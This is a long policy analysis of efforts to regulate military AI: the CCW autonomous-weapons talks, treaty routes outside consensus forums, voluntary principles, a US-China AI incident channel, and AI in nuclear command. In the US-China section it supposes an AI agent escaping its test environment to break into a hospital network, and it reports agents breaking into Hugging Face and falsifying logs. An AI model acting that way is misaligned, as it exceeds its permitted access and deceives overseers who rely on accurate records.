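For most of the talks, the central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It means that the control a weapon needs depends on where and how a force uses it. A gun firing at missiles over open sea might need only a crew that supervises it, while a munition over a town might need tight limits on its area and flying time, or a person who confirms each target. The phrase can cover different weapons, but it also lets each government judge what its own context requires.

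At the March 2026 session, the United States would not accept "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The difference matters because an officer can use judgement in good faith when launching a munition and then have no way to stop it. Control implies that people can still affect what the weapon does, or have at least limited it enough beforehand to know what it will do.

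The final report recognises the need for "control and human judgment", and delegates from the United States, Brazil and Norway later used the same word order. The new order may be a compromise, since "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control over a weapon. Governments with very different practices could therefore all claim to comply.

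### What the last week removed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, thought the July draft was a strong enough basis for negotiations. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to keep the draft intact, but they changed it. The table compares the drafts with the adopted report, as delegations described the report at a preparatory meeting a few days later.

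| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Required | Not required |
| Human judgement and control | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with a more basic list of measures |
| Major changes to a weapon's mission or targets | A human must authorise them | No such requirement |
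| Legal review after modification | Included | Not included |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | Included in December 2025, gone by July 2026 | Not included |
| Weapons designed to target people | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |

The loss of predictability is probably the most serious. A commander has to judge whether an attack will cause excessive harm to civilians, and can't do that without a good idea of what the weapon will hit. The report does keep a more general requirement that people can understand these weapons' anticipated effects. Traceability matters after an attack, when investigators need to find out whether the software, the operator or the commander caused a mistake.

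The limit to objects that are military by nature would have restricted autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status does not depend on how they are being used at the time. The ICRC gives the contrasting example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are aboard, but a weapon that has stored it as a target could strike after they have left.

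Delegations disagreed about how much of the two-tier approach survived. France said the report confirmed the approach, while Cuba complained that the text no longer reflected it. Both may have been partly right, since the report still contains prohibitions but these mostly repeat existing law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers to duties states already have. The ICRC likewise said that the report restated general rules without giving the people who develop and use these weapons the operational guidance they need.

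Austria blamed a few delegations, which it did not name, for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. The news agency RBC-Ukraine had reported in September that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate said the group had needed more time on questions such as when to review modified weapons. This explanation is plausible for modifications, because AI systems can change with every software update and a full legal review each time would be slow. It is less convincing for predictability, which Brazil said had been in all previous versions of the rolling text.

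Still, the report is useful because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted a definition that covers weapons they build or use. States had failed to agree on a definition for more than a decade, and negotiators would no longer have to begin by arguing over one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report left the next step to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference. At the preparatory meeting, the ICRC's delegate stressed that the old mandate was over and negotiations should begin. Most governments that spoke also wanted to move on to negotiations, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

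States had two main proposals to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador responsible for this part of the conference, then proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both proposals. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. He also reports that in a vote in the General Assembly's First Committee on 29 October, 163 states backed negotiations, nine abstained and only five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

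The United States proposed a five-year timetable. It had argued in September that an instrument would need more detailed legal and technical work, with subgroups of experts and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months, which is consistent with how long the 2003 protocol took. That protocol dealt with an easier subject, so the United States had some grounds for wanting more time. But five years is a long time to wait when armies are already starting to use these weapons, and the United States had not said that it would accept a binding treaty after those five years.

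Russia was more openly obstructive. On the first day, 16 November, it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The parties had to continue in informal meetings, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On the Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The dispute over observers also affected states that had not ratified the Convention. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, which has signed but not ratified it, shouted at the president of the conference.

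The talks ran overnight and ended shortly before five on Saturday morning, 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word but did not say which, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

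The expert group now has two years to work on the instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which asked only for elements. The weaker verb, "elaborate", may also matter less than campaigners fear, because diplomats can draft treaty language while "elaborating", and the 2002 mandate on explosive remnants also spoke only of an instrument. The more serious problem is that the parties, still including Russia, will have to agree by consensus on the legal status of whatever the group produces.

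### Who opposed a binding treaty?

Press accounts disagree about the other opponents. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a new binding law. The same account says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, which is hard to reconcile with listing Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany as opponents. Delegates' statements in September only partly support the list.

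Türkiye's delegate told the expert group on 4 September that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty or become the foundation of one, according to the United Nations transcript.

France does not fit the description. It said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and France and Germany had both signed a joint paper in 2025 that supported negotiating an instrument. In November France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, which was less than the seven states wanted but still included some binding law. Germany asked in September for work on "a meaningful instrument" and took no position on whether it should be binding.

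Britain, Japan and South Korea were vaguer. Britain wanted a mandate that could win broad support, Japan wanted rules that could win consensus, and South Korea wanted discussions to continue with all the major states present. In these statements, none of the three asked for a binding treaty or rejected one. They may have taken firmer positions in private in November. On the public evidence, they are better described as unwilling to press Russia and the United States than as opponents of a treaty.

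The Guardian describes China as supporting a protocol, or at least open to one. China's September statement was also cautious. It supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate everyone could accept, which commits China to very little while others are blocking the talks.

India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technologies, and Israel voted against negotiations in October. Russia stated its position most clearly. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

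The main opponents therefore resist in different ways. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. One diplomat quoted by Head Topics said only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. But the United States had voted against negotiations three weeks earlier, and Russia's refusal meant the United States did not have to block them itself.

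### Could the Conference on Disarmament do better?

The Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, could in principle negotiate on military AI. Its 65 members include all nine nuclear-armed states, but it has not completed a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996. Even then India blocked consensus on the final text, and supporters had to take the treaty to the General Assembly.

Members of the Conference on Disarmament need consensus on a programme of work before they can begin to negotiate, and they usually make talks on one subject depend on another. Some will not discuss a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons without progress on nuclear disarmament, while others want talks on weapons in space. In 2009 the members adopted a programme that included the ban on nuclear material, but Pakistan, which feared that a ban would lock in India's larger stocks, stopped the work from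 starting.

The Conference could take up AI under its mandate. Its agenda includes new types of weapons of mass destruction and a comprehensive programme of disarmament, and members can raise other relevant subjects in their speeches. It could also cover more than the Convention's expert group, whose mandate includes lethal autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to an officer.

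The Conference on Disarmament would be a worse place to negotiate than the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States, Russia, India and Israel are all members, so the governments most sceptical of binding rules could still block them. Moving there would exclude about half of the Convention's parties from decisions, and it would add AI to a list of subjects on which states already block progress to get their way on others. The Conference could hold a useful debate, but the Convention's experts have already been debating the subject for more than ten years.

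### Is consensus worth the price?

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, since a treaty that bound only states such as Austria and Panama would not make American or Russian drones any safer. Singapore's delegate called a binding treaty the gold standard for many states, but said that one without the countries that develop and operate these weapons would hardly be effective.

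US behaviour supports this argument. The United States stayed away from the General Assembly's exchanges on military AI in June 2026, but it took part in the expert group and accepted and praised its final report. The American delegate said the CCW framework had "just shown that it can deliver". This may be partly because the group's work was more technical than the Assembly's, but the consensus rule probably helped too, because nobody could outvote the United States. A definition the United States and Russia have accepted is also more likely to affect how their armed forces write orders and buy weapons than one they opposed.

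The weakness of the argument is that a blocking state gives up almost nothing by staying in the talks. If the expert group had collapsed on 4 September, supporters of a treaty would have lost three years of work, while Russia would have kept the freedom it wanted. The supporters therefore had more reason to accept deletions. Belgium had warned in March against a "deleting through consensus spree", but it could not credibly threaten to abandon a text it had spent three years improving.

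Austria made a related point in an earlier argument over the definition, saying that adopting a poor one just for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States answered that states needed both quality and consensus and could have both. The September report only partly supports the American view, because the definition came out fairly well but many of the rules that would have given it practical effect were dropped.

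States also do not need a veto to protect themselves from unwanted obligations. A protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia could let one pass and decline to join. By blocking a protocol, Russia also prevents other states from using the Convention to bind themselves. Russia may still object because a protocol could make some weapons harder to export or defend in public. Its rules might also eventually bind states that had not joined, as customary law, which develops from what states generally do and accept as law. Türkiye was worried enough about this to state that it did not regard the September text as settled customary law. These political interests are real, but they are a weaker reason for a veto than protecting a state from duties it never accepted.

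The parties could in theory change how they decide, but they adopt their rules of procedure by consensus too. Panama pointed to Article 8 of the Convention, which lets a majority of at least 18 parties call a conference on a new protocol. This would let negotiations begin without consensus on a mandate, but a single state could probably still block the text, because the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus.

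The supporters' best leverage is that they could take the subject to another forum, as other states did with cluster munitions in 2008. Russia's delegate said in September that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. This concern may explain why Russia accepted a weak mandate in November when it could have blocked any mandate. Blocking it would have risked a treaty written without Russia. The threat works best if the supporters prepare to move before 2028, since a state that would be content to see the deadline pass has no reason to worry about it.

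## What can states agree outside the consensus forums?

States that want rules on military AI can write them without the consent of Russia or the United States. They can negotiate a treaty among themselves or endorse voluntary principles, and the two leading rivals can deal with each other directly. No outsider can veto these arrangements, but a state that objects can decline to join.

### Treaties made without the objectors

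Like-minded governments can hold their own negotiations. Canada started such talks on anti-personnel mines in October 1996, after the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines without banning them. States adopted a ban 11 months later. Norway started similar talks in February 2007 on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted a treaty 15 months later.

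Supporters of a treaty can also use the General Assembly, where a few objectors cannot stop a vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which forbids governments from exporting arms they know will be used for atrocities. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. For the treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Assembly called a conference that could decide by vote from the start, and 122 states adopted the treaty in July 2017.

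| Treaty | Parties | Main states outside | What outsiders have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | About 160 | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Legal exports almost ceased. The US has not used mines on a large scale since 1991. Russia has laid them widely in Ukraine. |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | About 110 | US, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine | The last US manufacturer stopped production in 2016. The US sent stocks to Ukraine from 2023. Russia and Ukraine have both used them. |
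| Arms trade, 2013 | More than 110 | US, Russia, India | Little visible change, though China joined in 2020. |
| Nuclear prohibition, 2017 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and most of their allies | None has disarmed, and all are modernising their arsenals. |

The first two treaties probably had some effect on states that did not join them, but it is easy to overstate. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the ban, and has since fought few wars in which it needed them. The restraint weakened when a large war came. In 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which had joined the ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the ban.

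This is a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A state that borders a well-armed state outside the treaty has the most reason to want these weapons, and joining would mean going without them.

### How many states would join?

The Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Stop Killer Robots published the committee results in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

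| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Opponents in either vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | No vote by the end of November | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, US |

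The rise in yes votes in the full Assembly, from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, mostly reflects higher participation rather than growing support. The yes votes came from 91% of the 167 states that took part in 2023 and 90% of the 184 that took part in 2024. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* names five of the additional states that voted yes in 2024, including Botswana and Grenada, and none of the five is a likely developer of these weapons.

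Supporters raised their demands over time without losing many votes, although the United States moved from yes to no in 2025. The 2023 resolution asked for a report, and the 2024 resolution called for two days of talks in New York. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for the negotiations themselves.

The New York talks in May 2025 drew 96 states, where they could discuss matters that the CCW talks in Geneva mostly leave aside, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. But Bruun and colleagues report that most states still preferred the CCW as the main forum.

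How states vote on a resolution does not reliably predict whether they will join a treaty. In 1996 the United States sponsored an Assembly resolution urging a ban on anti-personnel mines, which passed with no votes against, but it did not join the treaty that banned them. It also voted for the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it. China abstained in the vote on that treaty but joined it seven years later.

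*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) lists 130 states that have said they want a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which is a better starting point for estimating how many would join one. The number of states that have joined the Arms Trade Treaty is about three quarters of the number that voted for it. For the nuclear ban, the figure is about 60%. If those ratios held, a treaty on autonomous weapons would eventually have between 80 and 100 parties. This is only a rough guess, since the ratio for the ban on mines was much higher.

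Most of the important developers would probably be missing from a treaty negotiated outside the consensus forums. The United States, Russia and Israel vote against even a call to negotiate. China abstained in 2023 and 2025. Türkiye, a major drone exporter, and Poland, which is leaving the ban on mines, also abstained in 2025. India opposed the first resolution, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). It did not oppose the third, but it still wants deliberation rather than a treaty. The powers that might join are France and Germany, which have supported negotiations.

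### What could happen after Geneva?

The 2026 Review Conference of the CCW gave its expert group two more years to work on an instrument, so supporters must decide whether to wait. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start a process elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, told Deen (2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*) that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to start one. He said that whether they will depends on the results of the next two years and on their political will. No group of states had announced such a process by the end of November 2026.

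Supporters could first use Article 8 of the CCW to seek a conference on a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General would ask every party to the CCW, and 65 would have to agree, one fewer than the 66 that Stop Killer Robots counted as ready to negotiate. The attempt would fail if two of those governments did not agree. Even if it succeeded, Russia could probably still block the text.

An independent process would avoid this problem and let its sponsors write stricter rules. They could restore the predictability requirement that the Geneva text lost, and ban autonomous weapons that target people. But stricter rules would make the main developers even less likely to join, at least at first.

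### Would the treaty change how outsiders behave?

Supporters of a treaty without the major powers argue that it would still influence them by setting a norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct. The argument has four premises:

1. A written rule gives governments and campaigners a common standard for judging a weapon.
2. Members follow the rule in ways that affect outsiders, for instance by refusing to buy the weapon or let allies store it on their territory.
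3. Outsiders therefore pay a price for using the weapon, in reputation, sales or military cooperation.
4. For some outsiders, this price is higher than the military benefit of the weapon.

It follows that the treaty would reduce use even among states that never join.

The first premise holds more easily for mines than for autonomous weapons. The treaty on mines forbids members to have any mines beyond a few for training. A treaty on autonomous weapons would ban some and set conditions on the rest, and critics might not be able to tell whether a particular strike met a condition such as "appropriate" human control. The definition agreed in Geneva would help, but only by settling which weapons the rules cover.

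There is good evidence that a treaty can influence states that haven't joined it. After Britain joined the treaty on cluster munitions, the United States removed its stocks from British territory. France and Germany could exert similar pressure if they joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, because American and European forces train together and buy each other's equipment. A treaty without any large military power would have much less leverage.

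The third premise depends on outsiders being caught. Clearance teams can find a mine and often identify its maker. A drone's wreckage may not show whether a person or software chose the target, since the same model can often work both ways. The attacker's records could settle the question, but the attacker has little reason to release them. Critics could still condemn a state for buying or openly advertising autonomous weapons, but proving how it had used them would be harder.

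The fourth premise is the weakest. The major armies found mines useful but could fight without them. Drones are far more important. Deen reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called them "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". People still steer many drones by radio, and an enemy can jam the link. A drone that finds its own target keeps working without it, so an army under heavy jamming would lose a great deal by renouncing autonomy.

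Critics add that AI carries no stigma comparable to that of mines. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children who had lost legs years after a war ended. Software provides no such images, and AI has many harmless uses. Some governments also claim that autonomous weapons will reduce civilian deaths, a claim hardly anyone made for mines.

This objection is partly right. It is hard to imagine public revulsion against "military AI" as a whole, which includes software for ordering spare parts. But mines were standard equipment in most armies before the campaign against them, so the campaign largely created the stigma. States also banned blinding lasers before the public had seen any victims. A machine that picks out people to kill could provoke a similar reaction, which is probably the best reason for a treaty to single out weapons that target people.

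Such a ban might restrain exporters and European allies, and it could make some police forces reluctant to buy these weapons. It would do little to slow the competition in software that finds tanks, ships and air defences, which matters more to the military balance between the United States, China and Russia.

### Voluntary principles

Governments that will not accept a treaty may still endorse principles. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the main effort, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action for states to develop national strategies and share what they learned. The call put no limit on any weapon.

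The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" with more specific advice on human control, risk assessment and testing. About 60 states again endorsed it, but this time China did not. The third, in A Coruña, Spain, was held in February 2026, five months late. Its text listed about 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed it, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

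The United States had also led its own effort, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, published in final form in November 2023. Under the declaration, states should define what each system is for, test it throughout its life, be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly, and have senior officials oversee high-risk uses. Nearly 60 states endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia did not.

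Support for the summit texts has therefore fallen as they have become more detailed. The change of government in Washington probably explains part of the drop at A Coruña, since some allies may have hesitated to sign without the United States. Other governments may endorse the text later. But in December 2025 the Assembly resolution on military AI, also led by the Netherlands and South Korea, received 167 votes. States are evidently much more willing to vote for talks than to endorse principles for their own armed forces, even unenforceable ones.

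These principles are most useful where no state gains by breaking them. An army that fails to test its targeting software risks hitting its own troops, so it has good reason to test even if its rivals don't. Shared advice can help it test properly, and an independent commission set up at the first summit published a long report of such advice in September 2025. The principles are much less useful where restraint gives a rival an advantage. If an army believes that an officer's review takes two minutes per target and that its enemy skips this step, a voluntary text gives it little reason to keep the review.

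### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have tried a third approach, talking to each other about accidents. Their leaders first agreed to talks on AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. At the first meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls on technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries reached a short understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024, but the Trump administration let the talks lapse.

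It returned to them in May 2026, after Anthropic built a model, Mythos, that officials in both countries feared could be used as a cyberweapon. In September the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reported. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for such incidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

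Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and breaks into an American hospital's network. The Americans trace the intrusion to China and have to decide whether it is an attack. A quick call from Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake, but several things have to happen before Beijing can call.

Officials can share only the AI incidents they know about, so the planned US-China incident channel depends on companies telling their own governments. A company may prefer to keep quiet, or may not know about an incident itself. When agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they falsified logs to hide their activity. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious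 incidents.

The governments then need a threshold for calling. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a hospital's records without damaging anything would require a call under Triolo's test but might not under Chan's. A low threshold would produce many trivial alerts, while a high one could delay the call until the damage was done.

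Someone also has to answer the call and understand it, which Triolo thinks would require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. For an incident affecting nuclear command, Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says the message should quickly reach both leaders. Good staff cannot help if their superiors refuse to talk, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

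A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, since it could send that claim without proof. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more believable than an excuse afterwards, so a quick warning would build trust as well as limit damage. Evidence such as logs would build more trust, but it might reveal how a model works or how a company protects it. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

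The two governments have settled few of these points in public. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026), the White House set no starting date for the channel and did not define the incidents or information it would cover. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

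It is also unclear whether the November round took place as planned. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent afterwards described an unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. But press accounts of the trip don't mention a separate round of expert talks or a working channel.

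The channel would not limit what either country builds. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. But neither government gains if the other mistakes an accidental cyberattack for an act of war.

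## Can any body keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions?

No international body can keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because none has authority over the systems states use to prepare and transmit those decisions. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) have all said that humans will stay in control. But nobody can check whether they keep these promises, and some don't cover the software that shapes what a leader knows.

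### From sensor to launch order

A state that suspects a nuclear attack goes through five steps, and AI could enter at each of them.

| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter | Does a rule that humans decide cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects | Discarding false signals, such as sunlight on clouds | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack | Merging the sensors into one picture with a confidence score | No |
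| Advice | Commanders give the leader options | Ranking options and predicting the enemy's response | No |
| Decision | The leader orders a launch or refuses | Issuing the order without a person | Yes |
| Transmission | The order reaches the crews, who authenticate it and carry it out | Rerouting messages around damaged links, updating targets | Only if software sends an order that nobody gave |

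A ban on fully automatic launch would address a real temptation, because a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to let a machine retaliate for them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders in that case, although officers in a bunker apparently still had to act. The ban would keep such officers in the launch process, but it would not affect the software used to alert them to an attack.

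### How a human could approve a mistake

Suppose that during a crisis, satellites register sunlight on clouds over an enemy's missile fields as flashes of heat. The warning software discards most of the flashes as fires but classifies 30 as launches. Three minutes later, officers see 30 tracks on a map. By the eighth minute, the president is on the phone with three options, ranked by another program. Missiles take about half an hour to fly between continents, so if the president waits for more evidence, the country could lose its own missiles on the ground. In the twelfth minute, the president chooses the top option. The decision is based on a false alarm, but it complies with a rule that a human must make it.

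A president who hears that the software is right on 99.9% of days could easily think an alarm means an attack is almost certain, even when most alarms are false. To take an example with invented numbers, the software might never miss an attack but give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while the chance of a real attack on any day of the crisis is one in 10,000. In 10,000 such days there would be about ten false alarms and one real attack, so only about 9% of alarms would be real.

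If a second, independent sensor had the same error rate, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, so a joint alarm would be real about 99% of the time. This is why the US military looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. But if one program processes both the satellite and the radar data, it may make the same mistake with each. The second alarm would then add little evidence, but the president would still be told that two sensors agree.

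AI could also prevent false alarms. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. Better software might have filtered out the reflections before they triggered an alarm. But an officer whose software had been right for ten years would probably be less willing than Petrov to doubt it.

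### What resolution 80/23 demands

The UN General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command and control in resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025. It demanded that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems". This covers more than the launch decision, because the systems include sensors and communications. The Assembly also warned in the preamble that technical faults, intrusions and biases could cause AI to produce misleading outputs, which could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

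The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It also asks them to voluntarily share with other states how they implement these policies, as far as national security allows. Its operative paragraphs do not define control or oversight, so a government could claim that one technician watching the warning software is enough oversight.

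The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the UK and the US. So did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, the United Nations reported. China, India and Pakistan did not. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained in committee, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

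France, the UK and the US gave their reasons jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and restated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) referred to the joint statement and added no separate reason.

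Their objection is a weak reason to vote no. The resolution does not forbid states to use AI in sensing, where it may well have benefits. It asks for human control over systems "including those that integrate" AI, which assumes that states will integrate it. The three governments' own promise is also unusually broad, since "informing" a decision seems to cover assessment and advice, and "executing" it covers transmission.

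They may have had other reasons. Publishing a policy invites questions about how it works, and the United States had asked for fewer recurring votes on nuclear resolutions. It also said that the obstacle to disarmament was Chinese and Russian behaviour rather than a shortage of conferences or joint statements. The United States was not alone in resisting more UN discussion. Eight states voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, and 44 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

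Analysts disagree about what the resolution achieved. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, called it a key platform for continued dialogue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), valued it for drawing attention to how AI could cause unintended escalation within the decision process. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, stressed that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit it. The Bulletin has the best case, because the resolution's wording covers steps that a promise about the launch decision alone leaves out. The resolution is a weak platform for dialogue because most of the states that could act on it voted against it.

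### The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of 2026

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament, and the other parties promise not to acquire any. The parties discussed AI at their review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The first draft of the outcome document, dated 6 May, called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Several states wanted more in it about AI in command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). A week later, the conference president, Do Hung Viet, added a reference to the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

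In the draft of 21 May, Viet replaced the language on human control with a general mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", *One Day To Go* reports (Elbahtimy, 2026). Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, says in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that only Russia had opposed language on AI in nuclear command and control, and that the final draft dropped that language entirely. But Russia was not alone in weakening the document, since all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on their arsenals, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

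The parties failed to reach consensus mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons, which Iran rejected. AI did not cause the failure. If the two countries had settled their dispute, the parties would still have adopted a text without a commitment to human control. The next review conference is in 2031, but a preparatory meeting in 2028 could take up the subject.

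### What the leaders have promised

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

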